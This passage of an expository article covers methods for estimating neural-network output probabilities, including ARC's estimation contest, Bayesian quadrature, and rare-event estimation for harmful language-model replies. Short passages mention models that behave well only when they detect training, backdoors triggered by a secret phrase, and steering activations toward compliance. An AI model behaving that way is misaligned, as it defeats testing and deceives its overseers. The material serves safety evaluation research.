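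100/2ⁿ is an absurd best guess, since anyone who had to bet on the 101st input would bet on 1. The requirement makes more sense as a constraint on the design of estimators. ARC believes that if the network always returns 1, a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should have to use it. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere by reasoning about structure will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

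A simple example shows how large the gain over sampling could be. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of the network makes them independent. The frequency of catastrophes is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the conditions separately. Multiplying those estimates relies on independence. If the conditions tended to hold together, the true frequency could be as high as 10⁻⁶, and an explanation that missed this could underestimate it by a factor of a trillion.

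The argument that explanations should always exist rests on cases like this one. A circuit takes 100 random bits, and a rough calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, something must be causing it. Several gates may reuse the same input bits, in which case the explanation can include this. Or only the first ten bits may affect the output, and the circuit returns 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. An estimator given the fact that only those ten bits matter can still check all 1,024 combinations. With time for only 512 checks, it would do slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC conjectures only that an estimator can match sampling in general, not that it can do much better.

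### Why an explanation may not state the answer

The first version of the principle has a loophole, because the explanation π could be just the correct average, which the estimator could then copy. For the small network, π would be "0.178", which doesn't explain how the network works.

ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator is given a random context and has to estimate the average output over x, and its error is averaged over contexts. In the small network, x₁ could be the context. The average of y over x₂ is 0 whenever x₁ is negative and 0.453 when x₁ is 1, so the single number 0.178 is no longer much help. An explanation no longer than the weights is too short to list the answer for every possible context, so it has to convey something more general.

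This version still guarantees only that a good explanation exists, which is no practical help if no one can find it. A third version, "train and explain", adds a procedure for finding one. For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that takes about as long, uses the same random seed, and builds the explanation while training builds the weights. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe.

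The record of training matters because some facts about a network leave no compact trace in its weights. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random weights and keeps the set with the most extreme average output. The average may be extreme only because of the search, not because of any structure in the weights. Someone who watched the search knows that the weights are unusual, while someone given only the weights may see nothing to distinguish them from a typical draw. The trainer who kept drawing networks until one behaved well on (1, 1) is a smaller example of this.

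The explaining algorithm in this example can only assert that the weights are unusual, and the estimator has to accept this without checking it. ARC allows this because checking the explanation could multiply the time the estimator needs by up to the length of the weights, which is infeasible for a large model. The explanation therefore has to come from a trustworthy process. A developer who received a finished model and an explanation from somebody else would have neither the record nor a way to check the explanation.

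It is hard to say how believable the principle is as a general claim. Wu and colleagues call it bold and point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two strategies, without having the networks play. The principle can't be fully proved or refuted until "mechanistic" is defined, although a failure in one well-chosen case would be strong evidence against it.

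ARC has since tested a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conjecture holds in several settings, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logical formula of a standard type. But it fails in general, and an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling. It does confirm that for some computations, using structure helps less than ARC had hoped.

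### A contest on deeper networks

Cumulant propagation was known to be weak on deep networks, and in 2026 ARC paid people to work on the problem. ARC ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the contest platform AIcrowd. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every unit over Gaussian inputs. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote at the launch that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

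AIcrowd ranks entries by their squared error on the last layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget they use or by ½, whichever is larger. The networks in the warm-up round had 8 hidden layers of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced 32-layer networks of the same width, with a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations each, enough for about 65,000 forward passes.

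In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organizers report that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2 they changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. By the rough rule of n/L², this raises the expected advantage of second-order propagation from ¼ to 4. A win for propagation in Phase 2 would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had solved the problem of depth.

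Most of the detail about Phase 1 comes from contestants. The participant jamesrahenry (2026) compiled their public write-ups in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, with help from a language model. The figures below are for the 50 networks on the public board and come from individual entries, except those from the contest's own sampling run.

| Method | Squared error on the last layer (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
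| Team Puffi's propagation method | 26.6 |
| Plain sampling, run by the contest's grader | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's evenly spread inputs | 2.4 |
| Team Puffi's hybrid of spread inputs and propagation | 1.9 |
| ednacob's entry, first on the final public board (method unpublished) | 0.36 |

The successful sampling methods choose their inputs systematically rather than at random. They use the fact that multiplying an input to one of these networks by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. In the small network, for instance, f(1, 0) is 0.4 and f(2, 0) is 0.8. The methods can therefore average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, which mathematicians had designed to be spread very evenly in 256 dimensions. skye_nygaard (2026) reports an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with a method of this kind, using 64% of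 the budget.

It's unclear whether such a method counts as mechanistic. It uses almost no randomness, and a theorem guarantees that the directions give the right average for any polynomial of degree five or less. But for the part of the network's behavior that such polynomials don't capture, the method assumes that 66,048 directions represent all the others, and mechanistic estimators are supposed to avoid that assumption.

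### Why propagation fell behind

Contestants' measurements agree fairly well with the conjecture about depth. The first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that hyojun_kwon found the error of third-order propagation grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, then 16, then 32. An error proportional to (L/n)³ would grow eightfold each time the depth doubled. At 32 layers, fourth-order propagation ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

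The same participant traced the problem to the estimated means. At this scale of weights, an error in the mean at one layer passes to the next at nearly full size, so small errors accumulate over the 32 layers. Correcting them one at a time doesn't work well, because errors at different layers partly cancel, and removing one leaves others uncancelled. Another contestant, pscamillo, found that multiplying the final second-order estimates by 0.992 cut their squared error by a factor of about three. Nobody has derived that number, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would presumably not regard it as an insight into the network. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), which cover a separate prize for ideas, list tuned constants among the things ARC is less interested in.

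Whether plain sampling beats an analytic method depends on the compute budget as much as on the depth. jamesrahenry compared the two with equal compute, which allowed sampling a number of runs equal to twice the network's width. At width 256 and 32 layers, they did about equally well. The depth at which sampling began to do better rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. But at width 256 this comparison gave sampling only 512 runs, and the contest allowed about 65,000. Sampling keeps improving with more runs, while second-order propagation finishes its calculation and cannot use the remaining budget.

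Team Puffi's propagation method keeps a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants, with a few coefficients fitted on other random networks. By the team's count, it needs about half a billion operations. Sampling could make only about 120 runs with that many operations, and its error would be more than 100 times larger. At the full budget, plain sampling beats the method by a factor of four. The best method for a given network therefore depends on whether the user needs a quick estimate or a precise one, and the contest's scoring favored precise estimates.

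The hybrids use propagation where it is accurate. In Team Puffi's, propagation estimates the average of each unit at the ninth layer, where its errors are still small. The program compares these estimates with the averages from its sampled inputs, estimates how the difference affects the last layer, and subtracts most of that estimated effect. This reduced the final error by 17.6%, with a 95% interval of 7.8% to 26.3%, and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The gain is modest for such a complicated method, but neither sampling nor propagation could have achieved it alone.

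### The top of the public board

Nobody outside the teams knows how they got the best public scores. For a while, two entries had scores of about 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far below what any published method could reach. According to jamesrahenry, both disappeared without a public explanation when AIcrowd recomputed the leaderboard at the end of Phase 1. One of their authors then appeared in the middle of the leaderboard.

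It is reasonable to be suspicious of the scores, but that doesn't show that any particular entry is invalid. One contestant, mliston, disclosed a flaw in the software that counts operations, which let a program do about twice as much arithmetic as was counted, and acknowledged that their own best public score relied on it and was invalid. The new leader, ednacob, has about one-fifth the error of the best set of evenly spread directions. Another contestant has proved, for an idealized model of these networks, that no fixed set of the same number of inputs with nonnegative weights could do noticeably better than those directions. So ednacob's program either adapts to the particular network or does something that nobody has described.

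The published write-ups are also a skewed sample of the submissions. One contestant who published a write-up found that 864 of the 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. Contestants with a chance at the prize for the best score had a strong reason to keep their methods secret. Someone may therefore have had a propagation method that worked at 32 layers, though the organizers' remark about sampling makes this unlikely.

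After each phase, the organizers rerun selected submissions on newly generated networks, and those results, not the public leaderboard, decide the prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. The Phase 1 reruns were still in progress when Phase 2 opened, and Phase 2 submissions closed on October 17, 2026. A program fitted to the 50 public networks would lose its advantage in a rerun. The comparison between sampling and propagation is less likely to change, because several contestants measured it on networks they had generated themselves.

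Phase 1 was disappointing for ARC's larger argument but did not refute it. The theorems show an advantage only when the width is large enough for the depth, and 256 was apparently too small for 32 layers. The matching sampling principle is a claim about the best possible estimator, which a few weeks of competition can't be expected to find. Still, ARC had picked random networks as the easy case, and at a modest depth a large group of motivated people using strong language models did better by running the network than by avoiding running it.

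### From random weights to trained ones

All these results concern untrained weights. Wu and colleagues took a first step beyond them by using propagation for training. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the student's weights to reduce the estimated average difference between the two instead of a difference measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this is partly because their estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random once it starts learning. Fischer and colleagues (2022), whom they credit, had already used means and covariances alone to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits.

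In a network with trained weights, the important cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Suppose two hidden units independently take the values +1 and −1 at random, and a third is always their product. Their means and covariances are all 0, so an estimator that stops at the second order treats the three units as unrelated, even though their product is always 1. Random weights are very unlikely to produce such a pattern, but training can produce it if it helps with the task, and can do so as easily with 20 units as with 3. A layer of width 256 has about 10⁴⁸ cumulants of order 20, so an estimator can't track them all and needs outside information about which ones matter.

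The Alignment Research Center (ARC) intends the explanation, which it also calls advice, to do this job. It compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step is a procedure that updates the advice after each adjustment of the weights, so that it always identifies the cumulants that have become important. One proposal is for the advice to describe the kind of distribution that Winer hopes to find, from which the trained weights would be a typical draw. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The structure would then be in the scrambled version. Obfuscated programs pose a closely related difficulty.

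By 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had got no further with trained weights than a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the second layer of weights. ARC did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even in this case. Instead, it described the network as a polynomial in the inputs and supplied the coefficients as advice, which leaves an infinite sum to approximate. It reported substantial progress on that sum but no full solution. Training both layers, or adding a third, would make the problem harder still.

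In the pipeline Winer describes, a working estimator would take the advice and a description of the inputs and return a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. This would help with failures too rare to appear in any sample, since ordinary training can't correct mistakes that don't occur during training.

It would also revive Winer's objection to samples, because training a model against an estimator could select weights on which the estimator is wrong. In theory, the train-and-explain version of the principle covers this case, because it requires an explaining algorithm for every training algorithm, including one that consults the estimator. Nobody has yet produced such an explaining algorithm for a network whose layers are all trained.

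## Updating on runs of the network

Until someone finds such an algorithm, developers will learn about trained networks mostly by running them. A run settles one output and changes a person's credence about other outputs they think are related to it, so two people who have watched the same runs can disagree about the next one.

Suppose a network takes strings of n bits as input and always outputs 1 or −1. A reader who has no idea which output is more common starts with a credence of ½ in each, and so estimates that the average output over all 2ⁿ inputs is 0. They then run the network on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time.

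### A hundred outputs of 1

If the reader treats the outputs as independent, like tosses of a coin known to be fair, the 100 runs are no evidence about any other input, and the reader's credence that the next output is 1 stays at ½. Their estimate of the average rises only to 100/2ⁿ, which is about one ten-millionth for n = 30. The Alignment Research Center wants a mechanistic estimator to give this same estimate if it has found no structure in the network.

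Another reader might think that the network returns 1 with some unknown frequency p, and consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given p, the chance of 100 outputs of 1 in a row is p¹⁰⁰, so the runs shift this reader's credence heavily toward values of p near 1. Their credence that the next output is 1 is the average of p under the new weights:

∫p¹⁰¹ dp / ∫p¹⁰⁰ dp = (1/102)/(1/101) = 101/102,

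where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Statisticians know this as Laplace's rule of succession. For large n, the estimate of the average output is then 101/102 − 1/102, or about 0.98.

Both readers did the arithmetic correctly, but before running the network they had different views of how strongly any two outputs were correlated. Independence means a correlation of 0, while the uniform prior on p implies a correlation of 1/3. Priors that favor values of p near ½ imply correlations in between. The middle rows of the table use beta priors, a standard choice.

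| Prior correlation between two outputs | Credence that the 101st output is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 0.545 |
| 0.01 | 0.751 |
| 1/3 | 0.990 |

Complete independence is hard to defend as a credence. It gives 100 outputs of 1 in a row a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, while the uniform prior gives them 1/101. A reader who began with a credence of one in a million in the uniform prior and the rest in independence would consider the two about equally likely after 25 outputs of 1. After 40, they would have almost no credence left in independence.

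The weights can also show how two outputs are related, which is better than relying on a general prior. In the six-weight network, f(2, 2) must be twice f(1, 1), so one of these outputs determines the other. Good behavior on one input can also make misbehavior on another more likely, as it did for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) among networks with random directions.

### Counting prime factors

The rule that gave the strange answer of 100/2ⁿ works very well on one of Winer's examples. The question is whether numbers up to 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Let λ(i) be 1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let S be the average of λ over all 2³⁰ numbers.

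To estimate S by sampling, one would pick m numbers at random, compute λ for each, and divide the sum by m. Winer's mechanistic alternative divides the same sum by 2³⁰. It starts from the presumptions that λ is 1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Computing one value therefore leaves the guess of 0 for every other number in place and moves the estimate of S by only 1/2³⁰. (Winer's text gives half this amount, but his formula implies all of it.)

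For the numbers from 1 to 8, the values of λ are 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −2. Dividing by 8 gives −0.25, and dividing by 2³⁰ gives about −0.000000002. The second estimate is far better, since mathematicians have proved that the average of λ approaches zero as more numbers are included. Choosing eight numbers at random, instead of taking the first eight, would still typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.35.

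There is good reason to think that the values of λ are nearly uncorrelated, although nobody has proved it, and Winer accepts that an estimator built on this assumption could do terribly without further advice. But if a network gives 100 identical outputs, that is a strong reason to doubt that its outputs are nearly uncorrelated.

Winer allows a mechanistic estimator to choose its m numbers at random, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them to the remaining numbers. He applies the same restriction inside the network. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 random inputs, the estimator isn't allowed to extrapolate that pattern to other inputs.

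### What random inputs guarantee

A developer who relies on sampling can reply that they don't need a prior correlation. If the failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in 10,000 random inputs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% for every p above 0.0003. So a developer who tests 10,000 random inputs and concludes that the rate is below 0.0003 if none fail will be wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the network.

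The only probabilities in this argument come from the developer's random choice of inputs, so it holds even for a network that training selected for passing earlier tests, provided that the developer draws new inputs after the weights are fixed. This answers part of Winer's objection to samples. In the 100-run case, a reader who drew the inputs at random can conclude with 95% confidence that the network returns −1 for less than 3% of inputs, which puts the average output above 0.94. The estimate of 100/2ⁿ does not use this guarantee.

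The 95% is a property of the rule, and it can differ greatly from a reasonable credence in the developer's conclusion. Suppose someone who has studied the weights has a credence of 0.999 that the failure rate is 0.0004 and 0.001 that it is zero. At a rate of 0.0004, the chance of 10,000 clean draws is 1.8%. After seeing that many clean draws, this person should still have a credence of about 0.95 that the rate is 0.0004, which would make the developer's conclusion false. The guarantee is most useful to people who know little about the network.

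Random sampling also gives weak evidence about rare failures. If a network fails on one input in 100,000, then 10,000 randomly drawn inputs will include no failures about 90% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need to test about three billion such inputs without seeing a failure.

A change in the distribution of inputs can invalidate the guarantee. In the six-weight network, the output exceeds 2 for 0.22% of standard Gaussian inputs. If the standard deviation of the inputs doubles, the output exceeds 2 for 5.0% of them, more than twenty times as many. In general, if no input becomes more than k times as likely, the failure rate grows by at most a factor of k. But someone who searches for harmful prompts can make a particular prompt billions of times more likely than it was in testing, which makes this bound useless.

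Wu and Hilton consider the especially difficult case of a model that looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only there. They suggest testing it on a distribution that gives some probability to every input it could meet in deployment. This distribution would include the inputs that cause failures, but they could be so rare that a developer would never sample one.

### Interpolating between runs

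Unlike plain sampling, an emulator (the statistical stand-in that helps with code uncertainty) uses the fact that similar inputs often have similar outputs. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. The correlation between two outputs falls as the distance d between their inputs grows, commonly as k = exp(−d²/2).

Suppose a reader wants to estimate f(2, −0.5) in the six-weight network but can only look at runs on other inputs. Before any run, they give every output a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first run is f(2, 0) = 0.8. This input is 0.5 from the target, so k is 0.88. The estimate becomes 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.71, and its variance drops from 1 to 1 − 0.88², or 0.22.

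The second run is f(2, −1) = 1.6, also at a distance of 0.5 from the target. The two outputs have a correlation of 0.61, so they partly repeat the same information. Each therefore gets a weight of 0.88/(1 + 0.61) = 0.55, and the estimate is 0.55 × (0.8 + 1.6) = 1.32.

| Runs used | Estimate of f(2, −0.5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| f(2, 0) = 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| f(2, 0) = 0.8 and f(2, −1) = 1.6 | 1.32 | 0.17 |

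The true value is 1.2, so the estimate is reasonable. But the error bar depends only on the assumed correlations and the positions of the inputs, so it would still have been 0.17 if the second output had been 160.

With many input dimensions, the choice of correlation formula can determine the result. The networks in ARC's contest have 256 Gaussian inputs, and two random inputs are typically about 22.6 apart. With the formula above, the correlation between their outputs is around 10⁻¹¹¹, so a hundred runs would leave the credence about another random input unchanged, as if the reader had assumed independence. If the formula lets correlations fall off much more slowly with distance, the Gaussian process behaves more like the uniform prior. Text prompts also have no obvious distance between them, since changing one word can reverse a request.

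Bayesian quadrature applies the same update to an average. Suppose the reader wants the mean of f(2, x₂) when x₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 0. Averaging k over the interval gives the correlation of each run with this mean. The outputs of the two runs above each get a weight of 0.53, so the estimate is 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

The correct answer is 1.2, which equals the average of the two outputs because the network's output is a straight line over this interval. A reader could find that out from the weights, but the Gaussian process represents only a general expectation of smoothness.

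### O'Hagan's objection to Monte Carlo

O'Hagan argued for Bayesian quadrature in his 1987 paper "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound". He was writing for Bayesian statisticians, who had recently started using random sampling to compute difficult integrals. He objected that they were abandoning their own Bayesian principles in these calculations.

One of his complaints is that a Monte Carlo estimate depends on how the inputs were chosen, even when the inputs and outputs are the same. For the two runs with x₂ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the estimate is 1.2 if the reader drew these values uniformly from the interval. If the reader instead drew them from a distribution with a density of 1.5 at 0 and 0.5 at −1, the standard correction divides each output by its density. The estimate then becomes (0.8/1.5 + 1.6/0.5)/2 = 1.87, although the reader has learned the same facts about the network.

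He also objected that the method does not use the locations of the inputs. If a third draw gives x₂ = 0 again, the average of the three outputs falls to 1.07, even though rerunning a deterministic function on the same input gives no new information about it.

Both complaints are correct if the aim is a credence that reflects everything the reader has learned. But the guarantee from 10,000 draws comes from this same dependence on how the inputs were chosen. Someone who ignores the random choice has to rely on a prior, and for a large network they may not have one they trust.

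In *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, Owen (2019) gives practical reasons why sampling is hard to replace. The central limit theorem lets a user calculate the error bar from the scatter of the outputs, and pseudorandom number generators work remarkably well. The usual methods for Gaussian processes also need computation proportional to the cube of the number of runs. For 10,000 runs, they need about 10¹² operations in addition to the runs, while sampling only requires averaging the outputs. Owen still thinks the classical methods have weaknesses where probabilistic ones could help.

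He was commenting on probabilistic numerics, a field whose methods infer the unknown result of a calculation and return a probability distribution over it. Bayesian quadrature is one of its main methods. The field is close to a theory of logical uncertainty for numerical problems, since the distribution describes ignorance of a fixed mathematical quantity.

Because exact calculation takes cubic time, people often only approximate the Gaussian process, so the calculation of the error bar is also unfinished. Later work on computation-aware Gaussian processes includes the uncertainty from this unfinished calculation in the error bar. For example, suppose the reader has the outputs of both runs on the small network but has so far used only the first. Their variance for the target should be 0.22. Of this, 0.03 would remain even after they used both runs, and the other 0.19 is due to computation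 they haven't done. Reporting only the 0.03 would overstate the accuracy of the approximation's estimate of 0.71.

### Searching for rare outputs

Interpolation is of little use for an output that appears in none of the runs. Importance sampling deals with this by changing which inputs are likely. If p(x) is the probability of an input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under a new one, then

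Pr(output) = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the output occurs, 0 if not).

Suppose an output occurs for one input in a million, and a sampling distribution q makes every input that causes it 1,000 times as likely. About 66 of 65,536 runs will then produce the output, and each counts as 1/1,000 of an occurrence. Under the original distribution, 65,536 runs would usually produce none.

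Wu and Hilton compared two ways of finding q on small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of input, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words, and chose up to 256 rare output tokens for each kind. One version of importance sampling adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately, according to how much each token tends to raise the model's score for the target. The other version takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high score for the target.

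They also tested what they call activation extrapolation methods, which don't have to find an input that causes the output. These methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values and estimate how much of it lies in the region where the model would output the target token. In the main version, they run the model on 65,536 random inputs and split each set of final activations into a component along one important direction and a remainder. They then combine every component with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and count how many would produce the target. This applies the presumption of independence to the two parts. If both parts contribute equally to the output, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. If only one part matters, the method is no better than sampling.

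The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if its estimates were always 3.8 times too low, or always 11 times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the target's score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, positions adjusted separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
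| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version did best on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. With many more samples, the recombination method improved for a while but leveled off at a worse loss than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the method's independence assumption rather than to the number of runs.

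They are still interested in activation-based methods, because importance sampling needs to find inputs that produce the output in question. Suppose a model computed SHA-256, a function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. A search would find nothing and the estimate would be zero, but treating the function's outputs as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to training on the failures the search has found, which developers already do, while training it to lower an activation-based estimate could also reduce failures that nobody has found.

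These losses make importance sampling look more reliable than it would be in use. It often returned exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers for other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a developer wouldn't have those answers. Its method, which also works on activations, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them, and randomly changes the copies to explore nearby values.

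On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, this splitting method had less bias than recombining activations, which gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. But the splitting method's errors varied more from token to token. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while recombining activations did better when underestimates counted much more. The splitting method also depends on a distribution fitted to the activations, and a poor fit in the tails led to some severe underestimates.

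All of these tests used inputs with independently drawn tokens and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs, and that a developer could block a single dangerous token.

### The chance of a sampled reply

Most deployed language models draw each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. The chance of a harmful reply still follows mathematically from the model's token probabilities, so it is not an empirical matter like the chance of rain. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) gives the formula. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its successive tokens. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.09. The chance of a harmful reply is the sum of these products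 over all harmful replies.

For a given sampling temperature and a fixed test of harm, the weights and the prompt determine every number in that sum. The chance is therefore a mathematical fact, and someone who doesn't know whether it is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶ has logical uncertainty about it. In practice, people estimate it from samples.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior can be missed by checking only one reply per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, none phrased to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

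An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and over this many replies even a very accurate judge can make enough errors to distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The judge's errors can't explain all of the results, since those ranged from 17.9% to 99.5% across the five models, but they could account for some of the rarest cases.

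Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the replies to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to each request with fewer samples. They shift the model's activations in a direction associated with compliance, which makes harmful replies common, and then weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the shifted one. The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. About 500 were enough for a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

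Even an exact answer for one prompt may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

Another method from 2026, logit path extrapolation, estimates how often a model complies with a request rather than refusing. It uses a second version of the model with its tendency to refuse removed. Mixing the two versions' scores for each next token gives a series of models between them. Models close to the second version comply often enough that a few replies are enough to measure the rate. The logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line toward the original model, so extending the line gave an estimate of the original's rate. In a test on Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling.

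The factor of 30 comes from a limited task, in which the method ranked requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and had to put those it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries above those it wouldn't. Nothing guarantees the straight line either. An unsafe version of an agent might usually delete a database with one command, while the original's rare deletions come from a different one. The measured rates would then follow a different kind of failure from the original's.

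### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A company also wants to know what will happen on prompts it has never tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts by measuring, for each prompt in a test set, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behavior. A prompt that has never caused a failure can still have a failure probability of 0.001 or 0.00001, and a count of zero failures doesn't show this difference.

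The method fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extends it to larger numbers of prompts. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima, which suggests that −ln p for the worst prompt should fall as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose −ln p is 10 for the worst of 100 prompts and 5 for the worst of 1,000. The forecast is then 2.5 for the worst of 10,000 and 1.25 for the worst of 100,000. The four corresponding values of p are about 0.00005, 0.007, 0.08 and 0.29. The method therefore forecasts that the behavior will be common for the worst of 100,000 prompts, although no tested prompt had a probability above 1%.

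Jones and colleagues tested this on several versions of Claude with prompts meant to elicit instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of a specific harmful answer, which they could compute exactly in a single forward pass. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts' scores, was too low 72% of the time.

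These results are good evidence that risk often grows smoothly with the number of prompts. But the method must assume that untested prompts continue the pattern of the tested ones. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, the ten most dangerous prompts in an ordinary test set might show no sign of it. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test set, and didn't study changes in the kind of prompts people send.

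### The worth of one more run

A developer can't run every prompt, so they need to decide which runs are worth doing. Suppose they can release an agent for one job, and they gain 10 if its output is harmless and lose 1,000 if it is harmful. Their credence that the output is harmful is 0.02. Releasing the agent without a check has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so they should withhold it and get 0.

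If they can first run the agent safely on the exact input it will receive, with the same seed, they will release it only when the output is harmless, so the expected value is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. The check is therefore worth up to 9.8 because it would change what they do, even though its most likely result is the one they already expected.

| Credence that the output is harmful | Best choice without a check | Most the check is worth |
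|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Release | 1.0 |
| 0.0099 | Either | 9.9 |
| 0.02 | Withhold | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | Withhold | 5.0 |

The check is worth most at a credence of about 0.0099, where the developer is indifferent between releasing and withholding. At a credence of 0.001, it is worth only the expected loss it prevents, 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

Often the developer doesn't know the exact input and can only run the agent on a similar one. If they think the two outputs are independent, the run can't change their decision and is worth nothing. Suppose instead that the run would show a problem 90% of the time if the real output is harmful and 1% of the time if it isn't. The developer would release the agent after a clean result, and the run would be worth 0.98 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000, or about 7.7.

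If the run would reveal a problem only half the time, a clean result lowers the credence in a harmful output from 0.02 to about 0.0102. That is slightly too high to release the agent, so the run is worth nothing by itself. Two such runs on different inputs are worth about 4.6 together, because two clean results would lower the credence to about 0.005. This assumes that the second run could catch a problem the first one missed. If both inputs always give the same result, the second run adds no information and the pair is worth nothing.

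## Standards for judging such probabilities

Whether a run is worth doing depends on the developer's initial credence that the output will be harmful. The developer can't tell from the output whether that credence was well reasoned, because the output is either harmful or harmless, and a credence between 0 and 1 rules out neither. Coherence doesn't help, because the only coherent credences are 0 and 1 when the weights are known. A usable standard therefore has to apply to many credences together, or to the method that produced them.

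### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every credence p they use, a fraction p of the statements they assign it are true. Suppose several forecasters each give, for each of many standard Gaussian inputs, a credence that the six-weight network's output is positive.

| Method | Credences | Share of outputs that are positive | Average squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the base rate | 0.324 | 32.4% | 0.219 |
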